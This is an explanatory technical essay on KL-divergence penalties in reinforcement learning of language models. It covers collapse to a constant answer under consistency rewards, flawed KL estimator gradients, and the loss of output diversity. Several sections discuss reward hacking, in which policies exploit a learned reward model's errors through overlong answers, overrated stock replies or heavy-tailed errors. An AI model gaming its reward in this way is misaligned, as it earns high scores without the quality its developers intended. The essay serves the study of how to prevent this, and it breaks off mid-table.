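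The reward gap in a training run may be larger than the one the developer specified. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The GRPO code used in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, this makes the gap between a right and a wrong answer at least 2, and about 10 when one response in a hundred is right. The KL penalty is a separate term and is not divided, so a stated $\beta$ of 0.1 restrains the policy roughly as much as 0.05 would with the original rewards when the gap is 2, and as much as 0.01 would when the gap is 10.

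### A reward for agreeing with itself

Under a consistency reward, "7" earns more as the policy gives it more often. Suppose a question has two possible answers, both equally likely under the reference, and the policy gives "7" with probability $p$. The objective is

$$J(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2 - \beta\left[p\ln 2p + (1-p)\ln 2(1-p)\right]$$

and its slope is

$$J'(p) = 2(2p-1) - \beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

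The slope is zero at the even split for every $\beta$, and the curvature there is $4 - 4\beta$. The even split is therefore a maximum when $\beta$ exceeds 1. When $\beta$ is below 1 it is a minimum, so any small imbalance grows. The policy settles at about 76 to 24 at $\beta = 0.9$ and at about 98 to 2 at $\beta = 0.5$. Chance determines which answer dominates, since nothing in the question makes either one more likely. If an outside check gave both answers the same reward, the policy would stay at the even split for any $\beta$ above zero.

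The threshold is lower in practice because training code typically scores each sampled answer by how many of the others match it, then treats that score as a constant. This halves the pull toward agreement without changing its direction, just as the stop-gradient did in SimSiam without a predictor. The even split then becomes unstable only below $\beta = 0.5$, and the policy reaches a 98 to 2 split at $\beta = 0.25$.

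### The price of a constant answer

Suppose the policy answers "7" to every question. For each question, the divergence from the reference is $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(7)$. If the reference gives "7" a probability of 0.001, that is 6.9 nats. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty subtracts only 0.007 from the reward. If the policy's answers previously agreed half the time, agreement rises by 0.5. The penalty cancels this gain only when $\beta$ reaches $0.5/6.9$, or about 0.07.

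The same calculation works for other constant answers:

| Reference probability of the constant answer | Divergence in nats | $\beta$ that cancels a gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.04 |

The first row could describe a set of yes-or-no questions on which the policy learns to always answer "yes". The reference already gives that answer often, so the penalty is weak where a constant answer is easiest to reach. Always giving an answer that is a thousand times rarer under the reference raises the divergence by only 6.9 nats. When the reference probability varies between questions, the objective averages the divergence. If the reference gives "7" a probability of 0.1 on half the questions and 0.00001 on the other half, a policy that always answers "7" also has an average divergence of 6.9 nats.

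These illustrative figures cover only final answers. A language model usually writes some reasoning first, and the divergence between two distributions over full responses is never smaller than the divergence between their final answers, so 6.9 nats is a minimum. The divergence is this small only if the policy's reasoning matches what the reference writes when it answers "7". If the policy also writes the same text every time, every token adds to the divergence. Suppose each token of that text has a negative log-probability of 0.5 nats under the reference. A 400-token response then has a divergence of 200 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.2 at $\beta = 0.001$ and by 2 at $\beta = 0.01$. In that example, the penalty at $\beta = 0.01$ exceeds the reward gained from a fixed text but not the reward gained from a fixed answer. The models that Ye and colleagues trained on majority votes eventually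 gave the same final answer across entire batches, so a check for repeated text alone could miss this kind of collapse.

The penalty also affects which kind of agreement scores best. If the reference gives its most likely answer to a question a probability of 0.7, a policy that always chooses that answer has a KL divergence of only 0.36 nats on that question and also earns full agreement. A policy that does this on every question scores higher than one that always outputs "7", for any $\beta$ above zero. Its answers still depend on the question, although they are wrong wherever the reference's most likely answer is wrong.

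At small $\beta$, however, the penalty does not pull a policy back once it has collapsed. Suppose the policy always says "7" and moves 1% of its probability to an answer that the reference gives 90% of the time. The divergence falls by 0.12 nats, which adds only 0.00012 to the reward at $\beta = 0.001$, while agreement falls by about 0.02, so the move lowers the total reward. In this example, $\beta$ would have to exceed about 0.16 for the penalty to start pulling the policy back. A penalty that would initially have outweighed the gain from collapsing may be too weak to reverse the collapse later.

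### A proof that every answer survives

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) claim to prove that the KL penalty prevents a policy from collapsing. They train a generator to write faulty steps in mathematical solutions, and a second model to catch them. Both models have a KL penalty toward the starting model and an entropy bonus. According to their theorem, if the reference policy gives every possible output a probability above zero, so does the best policy. They conclude that the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic distribution or one confined to a few outputs.

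The theorem is correct, and the formula for $\pi^*$ makes the proof short, because a positive reference probability multiplied by an exponential is always positive. But a positive probability can still be negligible. In the paper's own training, the penalty and the entropy bonus both had a coefficient of 0.01. The generator earned 1 for a faulty step that fooled the other model, 0 for one that was caught, and −1 for a correct step. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and one earns one point more, the penalty alone makes that output about $e^{100}$, or $3 \times 10^{43}$, times more likely than the other. Adding the entropy bonus reduces this ratio to $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is still so large that the lower-scoring output would never appear in practice.

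Smaller gaps in reward leave more variety. If two faulty steps fool the other model 90% and 80% of the time, the first is about 150 times more likely than the second under the same settings. Juneja and colleagues also note that the best policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the KL coefficient approaches zero, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee against collapse.

Full support is also a poor test of whether the penalty is working. Language models convert their scores into probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. A policy trained without any penalty therefore also has full support, even if it outputs "7" 99.9999% of the time. A developer learns more from the probability that two sampled answers agree, or from the share of questions that receive the same answer.

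Korbak and colleagues make a related but more general argument. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on several if they tie, even when the reward perfectly matches what people want. They argue that the penalty prevents this by making a full distribution the target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that modest differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a $\beta$ of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution. Both groups are right about the formula, and their disagreement disappears once $\beta$ and the reward gap are given specific values.

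Two other analyses also emphasise tuning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to maximising expected reward; the KL penalty merely opposes that pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if the network cannot represent the ideal policy, a small $\beta$ tends to push training toward nearly deterministic policies.

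A penalty toward a fixed reference is therefore objective-based protection. It lowers the score of a constant answer, which a stop-gradient cannot do. The penalty protects against collapse only if it outweighs what the policy gains by collapsing. Whether it does depends on the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ and on how unlikely the collapsed answer is under the reference. If the reference moves toward the policy during training, the penalty for collapsing shrinks.

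### Penalties with the wrong gradient

All of this assumes that the code implements the penalty correctly, and several common versions do not. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio over responses that the policy samples, so changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often that response appears. If the code subtracts an estimate of the KL from the reward and treats it as a constant, the update reflects only the change in frequency. If the code adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the update reflects only the change in the log-ratios, because automatic differentiation doesn't differentiate through the random sampling.

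Three estimators are in common use. With $\delta = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

$$K1 = -\log\delta, \qquad K2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\delta)^2, \qquad K3 = \delta - 1 - \log\delta$$

K1 and K3 both give the correct divergence on average, but K3 usually varies less from sample to sample, which makes it attractive for measuring the divergence. Training, however, uses the gradient, which can be wrong even when the value is right. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) work out the gradients and compare the versions in training.

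The earlier example, in which the policy's split between "7" and "8" has moved from 60/40 to 90/10, shows the differences. The gradients below are with respect to the log-odds of "7". A positive number means the penalty pulls the probability of "7" back toward 0.6. The correct value for reverse KL is 0.161.

| Estimator and where it enters | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.161 | stable (Shah and colleagues) |
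| K2 in the loss | 0.161 | stable (Liu and colleagues) |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | stable, but less accurate than K1 in the reward (Shah and colleagues) |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | like no penalty (Liu and colleagues), or unstable (Shah and colleagues) |
| K3 in the reward | −0.139 | partial or complete collapse (Shah and colleagues) |

Using K1 in the loss fails because the reference probability is a constant, so it drops out when the code differentiates. The remaining gradient is 0.1 whenever the policy samples "7" and −0.9 whenever it samples "8". Since "7" comes up nine times as often, the two cancel on average and leave only noise. A chart could show the correct KL value throughout a run even though the penalty wasn't restraining the policy.

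Putting K3 in the reward is worse, because in this example it pushes the policy further from the reference. K3 is 0.07 for "7" and 1.61 for "8", so subtracting it from the reward mainly discourages "8", which the policy already gives too rarely.

Putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO popularised, gives the gradient of forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which swaps the two distributions in reverse KL. Forward KL heavily penalises a policy for abandoning answers that the reference gives. In the earlier example with a fixed reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the less rewarded answers keep 9.9% of the probability under forward KL, compared with 0.4% under reverse KL. With the agreement reward and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy splits about 85 to 15 instead of 98 to 2. Forward KL still lets the policy concentrate when $\beta$ is small, but less abruptly.

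In practice, K3 may not deliver this protection steadily. Suppose the policy has reached 0.999 for "7" and 0.001 for "8". The average gradient is 0.399, but almost all of it comes from the one "8" in every thousand responses, which contributes a gradient of about 399. Each "7" contributes 0.0004. A batch of 256 responses has a 77% chance of containing no "8", so the penalty exerts almost no pull for several batches and then a huge one. Liu and colleagues describe errors in both directions. When the policy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the reference does, the correct multiplier on its gradient is 6.9, but the multiplier from K3 in the loss never exceeds 1. When the policy has almost dropped an answer, K3's multiplier can become enormous.

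A developer can test an implementation by starting the policy some distance from the reference and giving every response the same reward. A working penalty should move the policy back toward the reference. With K1 in the loss, the policy would only drift at random.

### Effects on stability

Shah and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on math problems with known answers, with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at some values. When they made four updates from each batch of responses instead of one, Qwen's training collapsed at every value. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value for both models. Collapse here means that accuracy broke down, not that a constant answer satisfied the reward.

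Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward was more accurate than K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the advantages were 16% and 4%. Raising $\beta$ lowered accuracy in both versions, so stronger protection was a disadvantage when the reward was already reliable. Shah and colleagues also found that adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, because each placement supplies the part that the other lacks.

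Liu and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with $\beta = 0.5$. Their runs with K1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs without a penalty. This result is compatible with the instability that Shah and colleagues saw, because noise that averages to zero may be harmless in one run and disruptive in another. K2 and K3 in the loss both restrained the policy, but K2 kept it closer to the reference and produced steadier rewards and response lengths.

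A penalty can also help when it is too small to change the best policy much. In a second set of experiments, Shah and colleagues trained models asynchronously, so the policy learned from responses written by earlier versions of itself. Some of these runs were unstable without a penalty, and a $\beta$ of 0.005 stabilised them when the code used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. At that setting, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{200}$, so the penalty hardly restricts where training should end. It probably helped by steadying the updates during training. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, also needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's weights. Both groups used rewards based on known answers, so their results are weak evidence about a consistency reward, under which steady updates could lead straight to a constant answer.

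### Whole responses and single tokens

The formula for $\pi^*$ treats a response as a single choice, but a language model writes it one token at a time. A sequence-level penalty penalizes each token for its own divergence from the reference and for the divergence of all later tokens, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's own divergence. If an unusual first word leads the policy into a passage that the reference would hardly ever write, the sequence-level penalty discourages the first word as well as the passage.

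The sequence-level version gives the correct gradient for the usual objective. The two versions are the same for one-token answers, but for longer responses the formula and figures above are only a rough guide to what a token-level penalty will do. K1 in the reward is normally a sequence-level penalty and K3 in the loss is a token-level one, so the comparison by Shah and colleagues changed both the estimator and the level of the penalty.

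Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend token-level penalties for long reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven sets of questions. WARP, an existing method with a sequence-level penalty and a moving reference, reached 10.6%, not far above the untrained model's 5.9%. GRPO, with a token-level penalty, reached 31.2%, and 34.8% with a moving reference added. Since WARP is a separate method, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of applying the penalty per token rather than per sequence. But long responses do make the sequence-level gradient noisier, because the term for an early token adds up the log-ratios of hundreds of later ones.

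The results therefore conflict on which level works better, and response length may explain part of the difference. Zhang and Ba also improved the token-level penalty. Their estimator computes the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely tokens at each position and samples one other token to estimate the rest. With the moving reference, this raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3% using forward KL and to 36.4% using reverse KL. Forward KL also kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training. The gradient that K3 produces by accident may therefore be reasonable to use deliberately, if it is estimated well.

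## Using the KL penalty against overoptimization of a learned reward

Most of the evidence on KL penalties comes from training against a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Its scores are only a proxy for what people want, and developers add the penalty mainly to limit overoptimization of that proxy.

### How a policy exploits a reward model

A reward model is usually trained so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response. The preference data covers only some kinds of response, and the scores for other kinds are guesses. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the data, the reward model may keep raising the score as answers grow far too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*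 (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this example and mentions policies that wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how a reward model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar text. They counted a response the policy wrote during training as unfamiliar if it contained any token that was very unlikely given the reward model's training data. Across three runs, the reward model agreed with a stronger model's preferences 72 to 76% of the time on familiar responses and 58 to 62% of the time on unfamiliar ones, when guessing would give 50%. The share of unfamiliar responses rose during training.

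Staying near the reference should therefore help, provided that the reference writes the kind of text the reward model learned from. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, express this as a bound. If $h(y)$ is the size of the reward model's error on response $y$, then for any $\lambda > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big]$$

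The last term depends only on the reference, so the KL divergence is the only part that changes during training. Suppose the reward model misjudges 1% of the reference's responses, each by 1 point. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the bound gives the largest share of misjudged responses that a policy could write at each distance:

| KL in nats | Largest possible share of misjudged responses |
|---|---|
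| 0.04 | 5% |
| 0.43 | 20% |
| 1.6 | 50% |
| 4.6 | 100% |

Below about half a nat the protection is substantial, but real runs go much further. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, quality peaked at between 27 and 45 nats, depending on the method. At 27 nats, every response from a policy could be of a kind that the reference produces about twice in a trillion attempts. Quality was still rising at that distance, so policies evidently don't find the worst possible errors. Measurements are therefore a better guide than the bound to how far a policy should move from the reference.

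### The gold-reward experiments

Collecting human judgments throughout training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

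With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and the starting score set to zero, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Gao and colleagues write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for $a$ and $b$, but $\beta$ here is the strength of the penalty. The peak lies at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score is 1.52 at a KL of 5, peaks at 1.79 at a KL of 20, and falls to 1.54 at a KL of 50. If a better reward model lowers $b$ to 0.35, the peak moves to a KL of 41 and rises to 2.24. In the experiments, $a$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore mainly let the policy move further before quality declined.

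Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

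The curve is different for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of only 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. Gains and losses both came at a much smaller KL than in reinforcement learning, so a KL limit that suits one method may be useless for the other.

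### How the penalty compares with stopping early

None of those reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues added penalties of several strengths, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the run settle sooner and at a lower KL, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run at that KL.

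At a given KL, the proxy score was higher with the penalty than without it, but the true reward was not. The proxy score may have been higher because the penalty discourages changes that don't raise that score. A developer who compared the two runs by their training reward would wrongly prefer the penalised one.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy. This limit slowed the drift from the starting model and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

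Later work has extended the curve and repeated the finding about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found that it had half the error of a quadratic. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a language model acting as judge, with penalty strengths from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking, meaning high scores without matching quality, at every penalty strength.

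Other papers report that the penalty clearly helps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, human raters gave poor scores to policies trained with $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) likewise found that an ordinary reward model led to a much better policy with a penalty than without one. These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues because they compare finished runs rather than policies at the same KL. A penalty can leave a run of fixed length near the peak when it would otherwise have ended well past it.

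To choose either a checkpoint or $\beta$, the developer needs a better measure of quality than the training reward. Stopping early often takes less compute, because one unpenalised run provides a series of checkpoints to compare, while each value of $\beta$ needs its own run.

### Errors with heavy tails

For some reward errors, a small KL gives no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the sum of real quality $V$ and an error $X$. It studies the case where the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

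Suppose a policy writes like the reference, except that with probability $10/t$ it produces a response whose reward is above $t$. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, however large $t$ is. The cost in KL depends on how rare such responses were under the reference:

| $t$ | New probability of a reward above $t$ | KL if it was $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL if it was $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
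|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the same gain in average reward takes less KL if it comes from rarer, more extreme responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL from the reference. If real quality is light-tailed, average quality then stays near the reference's level, so almost all of the gain in reward is error. This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. It proves that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty the reward and the KL would more likely grow together.

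Current reward models don't seem to meet the condition. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random tokens and on text from a chat model. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so more extreme errors may exist.

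A developer can rule out the problem by using a bounded reward, but clipping distorts the reward where real outcomes have heavy tails, as in stock trading. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more severely. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, the reward can't grow without limit at a fixed Rényi divergence.

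If the tails are light, the fall in gold scores must have another cause. When errors and quality are independent and both normally distributed, part of every gain in the proxy is a gain in quality, so quality never declines. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started.

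### A smaller region with the same wrong reward

Wang and colleagues object to relying on the penalty at all. They argue that the policy still maximises a wrong reward, only within a smaller region, so the penalty is a last-resort hedge that leaves the reward model's errors in place. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives an example from the formula for the best policy. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference, only their proxy rewards determine which one the policy favours. If the proxy wrongly scores the worse output 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy produces it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the better one. Raising $\beta$ to 1 cuts the ratio to 1.2, but it weakens the preference for better outputs just as much where the proxy is right.

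The penalty is still useful because the KL, unlike the reward model's error, can be measured at every step without new labels. A developer who finds the KL at which quality peaks in one run can use it as a limit for similar runs. The penalty also gives developers time to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts an extra gold score of $b\,d\ln k$. In the example with $b = 0.4$, replacing the reward model once on the way to a KL of 20 would add 1.24 to the peak of 1.79. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances covered in each stage sum to the total distance.

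The objection is correct that the KL penalty can't repair a wrong ranking, but repairing one requires knowing where it is wrong. Even Wang and colleagues, who don't penalise KL from a frozen reference, use it to estimate how far to distrust the reward.

### Setting β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty coefficient $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target KL, $K^*$, and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ during training. At each update, the controller computes the relative error $e = K/K^* - 1$, where $K$ is the current KL. It clips $e$ to between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, then multiplies $\beta$ by $1 + 0.1e$.

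If the KL target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error is 0.5. The controller caps this at 0.2 and raises $\beta$ by 2%. It takes 35 such updates to double $\beta$.

The controller can fail because it reacts slowly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run whose controller started at $\beta = 0.05$ drifted far from the original model. The penalty then grew until it outweighed the reward, which began to fall halfway through training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used a controller, starting $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4, but discarded any run that finished with a KL divergence above 20 nats, because larger divergences tended to come with repetitive text.

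Holding the policy at a target KL also doesn't guarantee good responses. Kwa and colleagues argue that, when errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, a policy at a fixed KL can keep raising its reward by making its rare extreme responses more extreme while its ordinary responses get worse.

In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Lambert describes a return to small fixed values of the KL coefficient $\beta$, such as 0.05 in one public code base, and often to no penalty when the reward is verifiable. In a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on $\beta = 0$.

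### Methods that did better than a plain penalty

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, penalise a change inside the network instead of a change in its output probabilities. They add up the absolute values entering the final layer, subtract the corresponding sum for the values leaving it, and call the difference energy loss. It rose during training and was especially high in responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, subtracts from the reward a multiple of the difference between the policy's energy loss and the starting model's. GPT-4 compared its responses with those of PPO with a KL penalty, both trained from Llama3-8B:

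| Test | EPPO better | Tie | KL penalty better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Harmless dialogue | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| General instructions | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Summaries | 57% | 25% | 18% |

EPPO still needs the starting model as a yardstick, but it allows the policy's wording to change more freely.

Dai and colleagues penalise the policy for straying from the reward model's training data rather than from the reference model. Their method, BSPO, trains the reward model to predict both the score and the next token in that data. During reinforcement learning, BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model gives a probability below 0.0001. The gold score kept rising at KL distances where runs with ordinary penalties of several strengths had already begun to overoptimize. In a more realistic test, with GPT-4o as the judge, the final BSPO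 policy beat the starting model 61.5% of the time, while PPO beat it 46.8% of the time.

Wang and colleagues assume that the true rewards may differ from the proxy's by some total amount, and minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is how much the policy loses compared with the best policy for the true rewards. If two responses have proxy rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 and the total possible error is 1, the policy that minimises worst-case regret picks the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the possible error is only 0.1, it always picks the first. In practice, the method adds a reward bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, and allows for more error as the KL grows.

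Its gold score peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters and five seeds per method. The comparison included no run with a KL penalty. If the penalty only acts like early stopping, a well-tuned one would have reached roughly PPO's peak of 1.20. BSPO peaked at 0.96 in the same comparison, below plain PPO, so the ranking of these methods depends heavily on the setup.

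How much a KL penalty helps also depends on the quality of the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that penalising large gradients worked better than a KL penalty, especially with weak reward models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* retrained its reward model to give cautious scores, and the policy then did better without a KL penalty than with one.

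### Why a fixed wrong reward differs from collapse

In all these experiments the reward is wrong, but it doesn't change as the policy changes. If a reward model overrates the answer "7" to some question, it does so by the same amount whether the policy gives that answer one time in a hundred or every time, whereas a consistency reward would grow as the answer became more common. A reward model also scores each response together with its prompt, so a policy that always gives the same response does well only if that response scores well on every prompt. This can happen if the model overrates some stock reply, but it gives no reward for agreement itself.

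A falling gold score is therefore not evidence of collapse, and a penalty that prevents the fall has not been shown to prevent collapse. The heavy-tail results also don't apply to a reward for agreement, because that reward lies between 0 and 1.

A KL limit that suits a learned reward can leave ample room for collapse under a consistency reward. In the earlier example, collapse to the constant answer "7" required a KL divergence of as little as 6.9 nats. This is well below the 20-nat limit used to filter out bad runs, and further below the 27 nats or more at which gold scores peaked in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

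A controller may not raise $\beta$ in time. In the earlier example of a policy that had collapsed to "7", the penalty began to pull the policy back only when $\beta$ exceeded about 0.16. If $\beta$ starts at 0.001 and the controller raises it by at most 2% per update, reaching 0.16 would take more than 250 updates.

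## Using the KL penalty to keep outputs diverse

A policy can lose diversity even when its reward is reliable. If algebra and geometry both solve a problem, a policy that always uses algebra still gets full reward. Losing geometry matters later, when algebra fails on a harder problem or when a developer samples many answers hoping that one is right. The reference policy still uses both methods, so a KL penalty for moving away from it should help preserve them.

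### Measuring diversity

Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$, is zero when a policy always gives the same response and 0.69 nats when it splits evenly between two. Developers usually compute it token by token, which takes little compute but can mislead, because a policy that rewords one solution in many ways has high token entropy. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that token entropy did not reflect differences in the approaches a model used or in how many problems extra samples solved.

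Variety can be measured within a prompt, by comparing several responses to the same question, or across prompts, by comparing responses to different questions. A policy that answers "7" to everything has neither kind. A policy that gives one fixed, correct answer to each question has no variety within prompts but plenty across them. Only the "7" policy has collapsed, so a developer worried about collapse should measure variety across prompts.

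Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model solves each question half the time, while another always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. The second model scores higher at pass@1, 60% to 50%. At pass@8 it still scores 60%, while the first scores 99.6%.

Another measure compares the policy with the reference on correct answers only. If the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, their shares of the correct total are 75% and 25%. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has a distance of zero, even though it no longer makes mistakes. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the forward KL between the two sets of shares is 0.60 nats.

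*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with human feedback handled unfamiliar prompts better than models that had only imitated examples, but gave much less varied responses to any one prompt. On some measures, variety across prompts fell too. Within the useful range, raising the KL weight made the outputs worse without restoring the variety. A large enough weight must eventually restore it, because the policy then can't move away from the reference at all.

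### What the ideal optimum preserves

With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the penalty weight $\beta$ is small, this policy is therefore close to the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* treats the filtered model as the distribution a diverse policy should reach. Without the penalty, a policy that repeats one correct answer scores as well as the filtered model.

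GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even this optimum is often not diverse, because it keeps any imbalance in the reference. If the reference favors one correct answer over another by 9 to 1, the rarer answer needs an extra reward of $\beta\ln 9$ to become equally likely, which is only 0.0022 at $\beta = 0.001$. An equally small extra reward for the more common answer would widen the split. In their view, the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more to diversity than the choice between forward and reverse KL. They propose small changes to the rewards of good answers, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the probability of its outcome.

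This argument explains why a policy might keep a skewed distribution, or sharpen one when rewards differ slightly, but not why it would stop producing answers that are common under the reference model and earn exactly the same reward as the answers it keeps.

### A policy that cannot reach the target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* studies that case in a model small enough to calculate exactly. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model samples each token based on all the earlier ones, and about 35% of its sequences are valid. The trained policy is a bigram model, which uses only the previous token, so it can't take the first token into account when it samples the last.

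The experiment trained this policy at different penalty strengths. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, but the policy ended up far below that:

| $\beta$ | Entropy | Most common sequences |
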